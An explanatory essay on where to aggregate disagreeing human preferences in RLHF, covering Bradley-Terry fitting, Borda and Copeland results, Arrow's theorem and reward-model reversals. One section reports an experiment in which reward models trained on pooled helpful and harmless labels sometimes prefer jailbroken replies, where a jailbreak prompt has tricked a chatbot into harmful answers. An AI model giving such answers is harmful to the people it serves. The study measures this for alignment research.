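# Where to combine human preferences in RLHF: at the ranking stage or the rating stage

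## How RLHF turns many people's judgments into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as tact or clarity. People compare several responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict which responses they favour, and its predictions then guide further training of the language model. The method took shape in 2017 with agents playing Atari games, was extended to language models in 2019 and became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of present-day post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. AI judges now make some of the comparisons that people used to make, though outsiders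 do not know what share they make for the latest models.

The evaluators (called "annotators" or "labelers" in much of the literature) who judge the responses often disagree. One evaluator may find a blunt answer about a medical symptom helpful while another finds it callous. Training uses a single number for each response, so their judgments have to be combined at some point. Developers can do this early, by combining evaluators' rankings before any network learns from them, or late, by predicting how each evaluator would rate a response and combining the predictions. Developers usually pool everyone's labels without deliberately choosing either option, so the fitting procedure determines how the judgments are combined.

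### The four steps

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out a simple base version of RLHF:

1. The developer assembles a database of prompts, each with a set of possible responses.
2. For each prompt, one evaluator ranks the responses from best to worst.
3. The rankings become training data for a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the response's rating.
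4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher ratings.

ChatGPT largely followed the training recipe of InstructGPT, another OpenAI model. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT's reward model drew on about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses to rank for each. Training then breaks each ranking into pairs, so four responses make six pairs and nine make 36. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

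In this base version, each prompt goes to one evaluator, so two people with opposite tastes may never judge the same set of responses. Their disagreement is then spread across different prompts instead of appearing as conflicting judgments of the same responses, and the reward model blends their preferences as it generalises.

### From comparisons to a reward

Step 3 needs a link between the numbers that the reward model outputs and the choices that people make. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward r, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring response A to response B depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards:

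P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance that the evaluator prefers A, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of these figures, so comparisons can determine the differences between rewards but not their absolute level. Economists call this formula the binary logit model of choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the formula becomes an assumption about social choice once the evaluators differ from one another.

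Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.73 that an evaluator prefers A. If the evaluator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the evaluator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the update narrows the gap. When many evaluators judge this pair and nothing else constrains the two rewards, the updates balance where the predicted probability equals the vote share, the fraction of evaluators who prefer A. A vote share of 73% produces a gap of about 1, and a vote share of 90% produces a gap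 of about 2.2.

The size of the reward gap between A and the alternative depends on how often people choose A. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that this frequency reflects random error around one reward that everyone shares. A hundred evaluators who each pick A 73% of the time therefore produce the same gap as 73 who always pick A and 27 who never do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating evaluators as interchangeable, with conflicting preferences counted as noisy readings of a common truth, whether or not one exists.

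### Why the size of a reward gap matters

If step 4 did nothing except maximise reward, sizes would hardly matter. The ideal language model would put all its probability on the top-rated response to each prompt, and a lead of 0.01 would serve as well as a lead of 10. Developers avoid training this way because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a language model that optimises it without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

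average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The number β sets the price of moving. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations used this penalty as of 2026.

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For any two responses this gives

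new odds of A against B = reference odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model gives 1% and 99% of the time. A reward gap of 1 in A's favour lifts A to 2.7%, while a gap of 5 lifts it to 60%. A has the higher reward in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of only 0.5 also lifts A to 60%. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the size of the gap still matters. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, a combining error that looked minor in the reward model can shift a great deal of probability. Any procedure that merges the evaluators' judgments therefore has to determine both which response wins and by how much.

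### Ordinal and cardinal information

An evaluator who ranks A above B above C gives ordinal information, which is an order without distances. B might be nearly as good as A or barely better than C. Cardinal information includes the distances. For example, ratings of 9, 8 and 2 show that B is close to A. The four-step pipeline uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert ordinal information into cardinal information, so the accuracy of the distances depends on the model's assumption about error.

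Social choice theory studies how individual votes, preferences or levels of welfare can be combined into collective ones. A social welfare function is a rule that takes every individual's ranking or rating of the options and returns one collective ranking or rating. There are many such rules, and they can produce very different results from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three standard rules each pick a different winner. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, which gives the ranking CBA. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, which gives ABC. Ranked pairs puts B on top.

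The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings alone into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions unless one person dictates the result. Theorists most often relax the condition that the collective order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order A and B. Another response is to ask people for more than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Amartya Sen above all with the view that orderings carry too little information for good social choices, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result.

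But cardinal rules usually need some way to compare one person's ratings with another's. Averaging makes sense only if a step from 5 to 7 on one evaluator's scale is worth about as much as the same step on someone else's, and Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Even with cardinal ratings, someone must still choose a rule for combining them. If three evaluators rate A at 9, 9 and 1, and all three rate B at 6, the average favours A by 6.3 to 6, while a rule that considers only the worst-off evaluator favours B by 6 to 1. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker et al., 2022) describes a system whose reward model predicted how far each person would agree with a candidate statement. A social welfare function then ranked the candidates, and it could be adjusted to give priority to the total, to the worst-off, or to something in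 between.

### Two places to combine judgments

The distinction between combining judgments early and late in the RLHF pipeline comes from Conitzer and colleagues. They argued that standard RLHF wrongly assumes one true reward behind everyone's choices. When evaluators really differ, fitting one reward model to all of them still combines their preferences, but in a way the group called "rather intransparent or flawed". Under idealised conditions, this hidden rule ranks responses by their Borda count. The group wanted developers to choose the social welfare function, the rule for combining preferences, openly, and said it could be applied at either point. They expected the result to be fairer and more widely accepted.

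The ranking stage lies between steps 2 and 3. Several evaluators rank the same responses, an ordinal social welfare function merges their rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the collective ranking.

The rating stage lies between steps 3 and 4. Combining preferences here means changing step 3 so that the network learns to predict how an evaluator with given features would rate a response. The developer then runs the network on a large sample of feature profiles that represents the people the system will affect, and uses a cardinal social welfare function to combine the predicted ratings into the reward for step 4.

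The 2024 proposal is a position paper. It sketches both procedures, reports no experiment with either, and leaves open which is better.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares RLHF with an election. Voting theorists usually assume a fixed list of candidates and voters who can rank them all. In RLHF, each evaluator judges a small subset of the possible responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. The paper therefore divides the task into generalising from the judgments people gave and aggregating judgments that conflict. If preferences are combined at the ranking stage, people's actual rankings are merged first, and the reward model generalises from the merged result. If they are combined at the rating stage, the model first predicts each evaluator's judgments, and those predictions are then merged, mostly for responses that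 the evaluators never read.

Some training methods allow only one of these orders. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to the full pipeline, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A developer can still merge rankings before making the pairs, but there are no ratings to merge between steps 3 and 4. To merge ratings, the developer would have to train individual reward models anyway and use their combined ratings to label new pairs.

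The ranking stage and the rating stage are places in the pipeline where a developer can combine preferences. Developers must also decide whether to ask evaluators at step 2 to order the responses or to score each one, a separate choice that Lambert discusses under the heading "Rankings vs. Ratings". Either kind of answer can be used at either stage. If evaluators score responses from 1 to 5, a developer can sort each evaluator's scores into a ranking and use it as a ballot for a voting rule at the ranking stage. If evaluators only compare responses, a developer can still train a model of each evaluator, because the Bradley-Terry model converts comparisons into numbers, and then average those numbers at the rating stage.

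Even when evaluators give detailed judgments, the detail may not reach the reward model. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic had evaluators mark their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, but reduced each mark to a choice of one response over the other before training. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes the same pattern in many of the major open-source RLHF projects, where developers reduce evaluators' graded judgments to two or three categories and the loss function in effect averages the results.

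## Pooling everyone's labels without choosing an aggregation rule

In pooled training, the usual practice, developers put all the evaluators' labels into one dataset, drop the identities and fit a single reward model to it. There is a reasonable case for this, since it needs only one label per comparison and doesn't require a record of who gave which label, a voting rule or extra models. It also works, at least in the sense that ChatGPT and the early Claude models were trained in roughly this way.

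### How developers collect the labels

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes how developers buy labels as of 2026. A developer agrees on detailed instructions with a data vendor, which organises the evaluators and delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Developers want comparisons between responses from their own current models, so they cannot simply reuse old labels. Outsiders know little about how disagreement is handled in the resulting datasets. Lambert reports that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods behind it.

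One label per comparison seems to be the norm, though the evidence is indirect. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give cost as a reason, since a second label for every comparison would roughly double it. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a public dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, but kept one random judgment per pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Some datasets have more overlap between annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used one in which three to five annotators rated the responses, and Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair before fitting.

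Developers have also given different reasons for pooling. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered evaluators' questions about edge cases and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

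Averaging away evaluators' disagreements makes sense if they are standing in for the researchers, since the disagreements are then mostly mistakes. But if evaluators mean different things by "helpful", the kind of average that training computes matters a good deal.

### Why pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that average is. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment without reaching the reward model, such as who the evaluator is. Let p(A, B) be the vote share for response A against response B. Then

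Borda(A) = the average of p(A, B) over all responses B

with A against itself counting as one half. This is the chance that a random evaluator prefers A to a randomly drawn response. Their theorem is that pooled Bradley-Terry training gives A a higher reward than B exactly when A has the higher Borda count.

The theorem rests on idealised assumptions. It assumes that the reward model can give each response any reward, whatever it gives the others. It also assumes that developers sample the pairs uniformly at random and have unlimited data, so that the recorded vote shares equal the true ones. A small penalty on large rewards keeps the solution finite, since a response that always won would otherwise get an infinite reward.

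The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging A's reward up or down cannot reduce the loss. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to r(A) is proportional to the predicted vote shares for A minus the actual ones, summed over A's rivals. Leaving out the small penalty and setting that slope to zero gives

average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Borda(A)

where σ is the logistic function. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each response's overall win rate, even when no set of rewards could reproduce every vote share. The left-hand side rises with r(A), so a response with a higher reward must have a higher win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

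Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across the evaluators' individual rankings, so it ignores how strongly anyone feels. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most feedback favours responses without this information, so the reward model scores those responses higher, even though the students who need the information lose far more than the others gain. The researchers acknowledge that ignoring strength of preference also has an advantage, because it prevents a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

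If disagreement has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses, the Borda order that pooling produces matches the order of average rewards. The two orders can differ when some responses are much more divisive than others.

The first assumption fails for real reward models because one network scores every response with the same weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every evaluator prefers A. Later work extended this result to richer classes of model. The Borda count is therefore an idealisation of pooled training, and an actual reward model may reflect the evaluators' preferences less well.

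### When the compromise wins

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths. Group A strongly favours long summaries, group B strongly favours short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium ones. Each evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their group's rewards.

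| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because the logistic curve flattens as reward gaps grow. Compared with short, medium's reward is 1 higher in groups A and C, so it gets 73% of their choices. In group B its reward is 3 lower, so it gets only 5%. Medium's overall vote share is 50.3%, because group B's strong preference puts its share 45 percentage points below an even split, while the mild preferences of A and C put theirs a combined 46 points above.

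Medium's lead in fitted reward is only about 0.013. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies medium's odds against short by 1.14. Training on the average reward would instead multiply short's odds against medium by 28. In this example, pooled training mostly erases the strong preferences for short and long summaries, and the language model ends up with almost no preference among lengths. Medium would win more clearly if evaluators were more consistent. If everyone always chose the response they rated higher, medium would get two-thirds of the votes against either rival, and the gap would grow to 0.69.

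Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and note the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Calling medium the wrong answer also assumes that the groups' rewards are on the same scale. Even if they are, anonymous comparisons cannot in general recover the average reward.

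It is harder to defend the way the result depends on which responses happen to be in the dataset. Medium wins both of its pairings in the summary example, so changing the sample cannot dislodge it. Shirali and colleagues give another example that is less stable. Two equally large groups assign these rewards to responses X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
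| Second group's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y beats X with 50.2% of the vote, but against Z, X gets 57.5% and Y only 52.0%. X therefore gains on Y as Z appears in more comparisons. If developers sample X and Y equally often, Y ranks first when Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but X does when Z makes up 4%. The evaluators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels from the same sample would not help.

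Adding a paraphrase of Z to the pool, and sampling it as often as Z, would have about the same effect as doubling Z's share. This seems a realistic concern when developers sample responses from their own models, because language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

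Real opinions can show the same instability. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as the options and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was no group's favourite, while the average reward favoured "not at all likely". Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. Answers about cars only loosely approximate judgments of a chatbot.

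### Training on helpful and harmless labels together

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on an Anthropic dataset that mixes two kinds of comparison. Evaluators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input doesn't include which criterion the evaluator used. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, on one part, the other, or both.

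They then scored 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was jailbroken, meaning the trick had worked. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with the helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

| Training labels and method | Preferred the jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
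|---|---|---|
| Helpful only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it still ranked the jailbroken reply above the safe one in a quarter of the pairs, half as often as the helpful-only model did. Nobody chose this tradeoff, though some developers might accept it.

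However, pooling seems to cause much less trouble when the text reveals why the labels differ. With the original labels, the reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The group therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Disagreement between people is probably closer to the relabelled version, since a prompt seldom reveals who will judge the answer. Still, the relabelled data is a constructed conflict between two instructions, and GPT-3.5 matched the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard as the labellers.

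The last four rows of the table use distributional preference learning, the group's proposed remedy. The reward model outputs a spread of possible rewards for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that splits evaluators even against much better or much worse rivals gets a wide spread. The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten fixed reward levels instead. Neither version needs to know who gave which label.

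The spread can help detect conflicting preferences. The group calculated the share of variation in reward that the responses explain. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for helpful-only training and 0.77 for harmless-only training, but 0.53 for both together. Detecting the conflict did not resolve it, because both distributional models still ranked the jailbroken reply higher by mean reward more often than the standard pooled model did. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which replaces the mean with the reward at the bottom 1% of the spread. This scoring is itself a severe rule for combining preferences, because it gives the least favourable view of a response something close to a veto.

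*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when its developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. They could avoid this by writing down which preference each pair was supposed to express. These early experiments, described without figures, suggest that conflicting labels can do harm beyond cancelling each other out.

### One label per comparison

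Xiao and colleagues offer the most direct theoretical defence of pooled training. They start by asking why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count fails standard tests of majority rule. One test is Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to always rank the Condorcet winner first if there is one. The Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of its rivals. Another test is pairwise majority consistency. Whenever the majority preferences on all pairs fit into a single ranking, a rule that passes this test returns that ranking.

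An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the Borda count fails. Sixty percent of evaluators value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value B at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values C at 2. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote and has by far the highest average reward. But B beats C with 90%, which gives B a higher Borda count than A, 0.60 to 0.57.

Xiao and colleagues prove that pooled training passes both tests if exactly one evaluator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Every vote share is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats, and a response that beats them all must come first.

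However, the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose a developer draws a random evaluator for each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9, which is also 36%. C wins both 4% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle with no winner. Pooled training recovers the winner in the labels, but that winner is as likely to be B as A, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. If one evaluator ranks all three responses, as in InstructGPT, the reward model reproduces that person's order.

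That person may also give a different answer at another time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of responses that draw on stored information about the user, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and slight preferences were less reliable, but the result suggests that a single label is an unreliable measure of one evaluator's preference, and even more so of a majority's.

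The guarantee probably weakens further when the reward model blends evaluators' preferences across prompts, because the theorem considers the responses to each prompt in isolation. If 60% of evaluators choose responses like A over responses like B, the network is trained on a 60/40 split across similar comparisons. For training purposes, the vote shares are then no longer all 0 or 1, and the Borda count can again rank B above A.

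Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of developers' unwillingness to pay for a second label. They recommend that when several people judge the same pair, developers take a majority vote before training the reward model.

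## The case for combining rankings before training the reward model

A majority vote on each pair is the simplest way to combine judgments at the ranking stage, but a developer can use any voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a full procedure in which a jury replaces the single evaluator. A voting rule merges the jurors' rankings into a collective ranking. The developer then breaks this ranking into pairs, labels the higher-ranked response in each pair as preferred, and trains one ordinary reward model on the pairs.

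The jury can change from prompt to prompt. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing evaluators the way organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members, so that a small group represents a large one. The voting rule can count all jurors equally or give more weight to experienced ones. Coyne mentions combining rankings by majority rule or a Condorcet ranking even in an outline of RLHF in its simplest form.

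### One jury and three collective rankings

The earlier example with 23 voters shows how the choice of rule affects the training data. Treat the voters as a jury that has ranked responses A, B and C:

| Evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C scores 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the collective ranking is CBA. Under instant runoff, C drops out first because it has six first places, against nine for B and eight for A. Four of C's supporters prefer A and two prefer B, so A beats B 12 to 11 and the ranking is ABC.

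Ranked pairs accepts the majority preferences from head-to-head votes one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would contradict those it has already accepted. C beats A by 15 to 8, and B beats C by 13 to 10. Together these results put B above A, so the rule skips A's 12–11 win over B and returns the ranking BCA.

The reward model would therefore receive different training pairs under each rule:

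| Pair | Jury's vote | Borda label | Instant runoff label | Ranked pairs label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 12 to 11 | B | A | B |
| B and C | B, 13 to 10 | C | B | B |
| C and A | C, 15 to 8 | C | A | C |

No pair gets the same label from all three rules. The jury's majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so every ranking overrides at least one of them. Ranked pairs overrides the narrowest majority, instant runoff overrides the widest, and the Borda count overrides the two narrowest.

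Cycles like this are uncommon when there are few evaluators and responses. If three evaluators rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. The chance grows with the number of responses, and Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that it approaches 100% even with three evaluators. Real evaluators share some opinions, which should make cycles rarer than in random rankings, but a developer who collects many responses per prompt should still expect some cycles.

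### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem explains why no voting rule escapes this kind of trouble completely. It sets four conditions:

- The rule must work for any set of individual rankings.
- Its output must be a proper ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- The collective order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order A and B. Theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

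With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four.

Majority voting on each pair meets the third and fourth conditions but produces a cycle in the 23-voter example. The Borda count always produces a ranking, apart from ties, but it fails the independence condition. Suppose the four evaluators who ranked the responses CAB switched to CBA. No evaluator's order of B and C would change, but B's score would rise from 24 to 28 and B would overtake C.

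In RLHF, the collective order of two responses may therefore depend on which other responses the jury ranked with them. This is a drawback, but it isn't a reason to prefer pooled training, which has the same weakness. The theorem also doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a rule will fail on a particular set of rankings. When the majority preferences fit into a single ranking, a rule such as ranked pairs returns that ranking.

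Meeting all of Arrow's conditions is also not necessarily a virtue. Standard RLHF with one evaluator per prompt meets them for each prompt because that evaluator is a dictator in Arrow's sense, meaning their ranking alone decides the result.

### What a developer gains by merging first

At the ranking stage, the developer combines rankings from jurors who have read the responses, whereas the rating stage relies mostly on predicted judgments. The ranking stage still requires some prediction, because the reward model has to score new responses, but errors in predicting individuals cannot distort the vote itself.

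A ranking also doesn't require a common scale. If one evaluator hates a response and another mildly dislikes it, nobody has to decide how much stronger the first reaction is. But the collective ranking, like pooled training, ignores how strongly people feel.

Combining rankings first also lets other people check the result, because anyone with the ballots and the voting rule can recompute the collective ranking and see which majorities it overrode. In pooled training, the compromise between evaluators exists only in the reward model's weights, mixed with the network's errors. Combining rankings first doesn't require personal data either. A developer might want demographic details to choose a representative jury, but the voting rule and the reward model never use them.

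Finally, the developer can keep the existing training code, because the reward model receives the same kind of preference pairs as before. I think this advantage is underrated, given how much engineering a working RLHF pipeline takes.

Some experimental evidence supports combining rankings first. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared ways of choosing and combining comparisons before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. With a virtually unlimited labelling budget, a method based on Borda and Copeland scores gave better collective rankings and more stable rewards than sampling pairs at random. The budget is an important qualification, because a jury needs several judgments where standard RLHF needs one. The methods also differed in which pairs people judged, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the voting rule.

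### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

A developer can apply part of this approach without asking for full rankings, by having several evaluators judge each pair and replacing their labels with the majority label. Xiao and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority votes.

Combining the rankings before training makes every vote share in the training data 0 or 1, as it is when each comparison has only one label. Responses that win more comparisons therefore get a higher reward.

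Majority labels can reverse the result of pooled training. In the earlier example, pooled training put B ahead of A despite A's 60% majorities. With majority labels, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first.

Xiao and colleagues show that this procedure passes the Condorcet and pairwise majority tests that the Borda count fails. It also guarantees that a response ranked first by more than half of the evaluators comes first, and that if every evaluator prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher (Pareto optimality). Their theorem assumes that every evaluator has ranked every response and that the reward model can give each response any reward.

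Halpern and colleagues point out that the many developers who already take a majority vote on each pair are using the Copeland rule. It is a respectable rule, but it handles cycles crudely. In the 23-voter example, A, B and C each win one pairing, so the reward model gives them equal rewards. Reinforcement learning then leaves their relative odds unchanged from the reference model. This may be sensible when voters are divided, but unlike ranked pairs, it treats C's 15–8 win over A and A's 12–11 win over B as equally informative.

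Majority labels also don't record how divided the jury was on each pair. Xiao and colleagues argue in the same paper that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a language model should ideally produce them 60% and 40% of the time. A developer who keeps only the majority label has discarded the vote counts needed to train such a model.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

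The Copeland result assumes a reward model that can assign any reward to any response. As mentioned earlier, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model computing a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. The features might be numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a response's text, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum.

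The reversal can happen even if everyone ranks every response and each person's ranking fits a weighted sum of the features. This result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

A small numerical version of their construction shows how this happens. Three evaluators judge responses that differ in formality and detail. The first two value both features equally, while the third cares only about avoiding formality. The dataset contains responses P, Q and R and a near copy of each, and the evaluators compare every pair. The copies of P and Q have 0.01 less formality than the originals. Of the three copies, the table includes only the copy of R, written R′.

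| Response | Formality | Detail | Score from first two | Score from third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All three evaluators prefer R′ to R, but the fitted reward model scores R higher. P and Q differ only in formality, and P wins by two votes to one. Q is both more formal and more detailed than R, yet it also wins by two votes to one. Since the extra detail doesn't improve the vote, the fit gives detail almost no weight, about 0.02 against 0.46 for formality. R′ is slightly less formal than R, so it gets the lower score. The unanimous vote for R′ does little to correct this, because R and R′ are so similar that changing the weights barely changes the loss on that pair.

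The reversed gap is tiny in this example. If the near copies are ten times further from the originals, the fit ranks R′ correctly. The theorem shows that reversals can occur, but it doesn't establish how often they occur in real data.

Merging the rankings first helps only partly. Ge and colleagues show that if training penalises disagreement with majorities instead of individuals, the reward model reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and the features can express it. But no rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality for this kind of reward model. When the features can't express the majority ranking, the model has to depart from the majority on at least one pair. Such a rule records a 51% majority and a unanimous one in the same way, so it can't ensure that the unanimous preference is kept.

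The proposed alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top down. It fills each position with the response that has the highest Copeland score, provided that some set of feature weights can produce the resulting ranking and that the ranking preserves every unanimous preference. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can check each candidate quickly.

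This rule satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also ensures that a winning response can't lose because an evaluator moves it higher. The developer doesn't need complete rankings, only which response a majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. The developer can estimate both from samples, though a small sample might wrongly suggest unanimity.

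Less appealingly, the rule can produce the same collective ranking for two separate groups of voters but a different one when their ballots are pooled. Ge and colleagues present their work as theory and don't claim that the rule trains better language models.

### Collective rankings that a reward model cannot reproduce

A voting rule can return any ranking, but a reward model may not be able to reproduce it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example. In it, responses A, B and C have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight gives the ranking CBA, a negative weight gives ABC, and no weight produces the other four rankings.

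In the 23-voter jury, for example, a developer who chooses ranked pairs gets the collective ranking BCA and trains the reward model on three pairs that favour B over C, B over A, and C over A. The best-fitting weight is about 0.76, which gives A a reward of 0, B 0.76 and C 1.5. The reward model therefore ranks the responses CBA, which is the Borda order, and checking the voting rule alone would not reveal this.

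Real reward models use thousands of features, so they can probably express almost any ranking of the few responses to a single prompt. But the same weights have to work for every prompt. A dataset the size of InstructGPT's ranks at least 130,000 responses, each against the others for its prompt. It would be hard to reproduce all of those rankings by adjusting only the weights on fixed features. Developers usually train the rest of the network as well, which lets the model fit more of the rankings.

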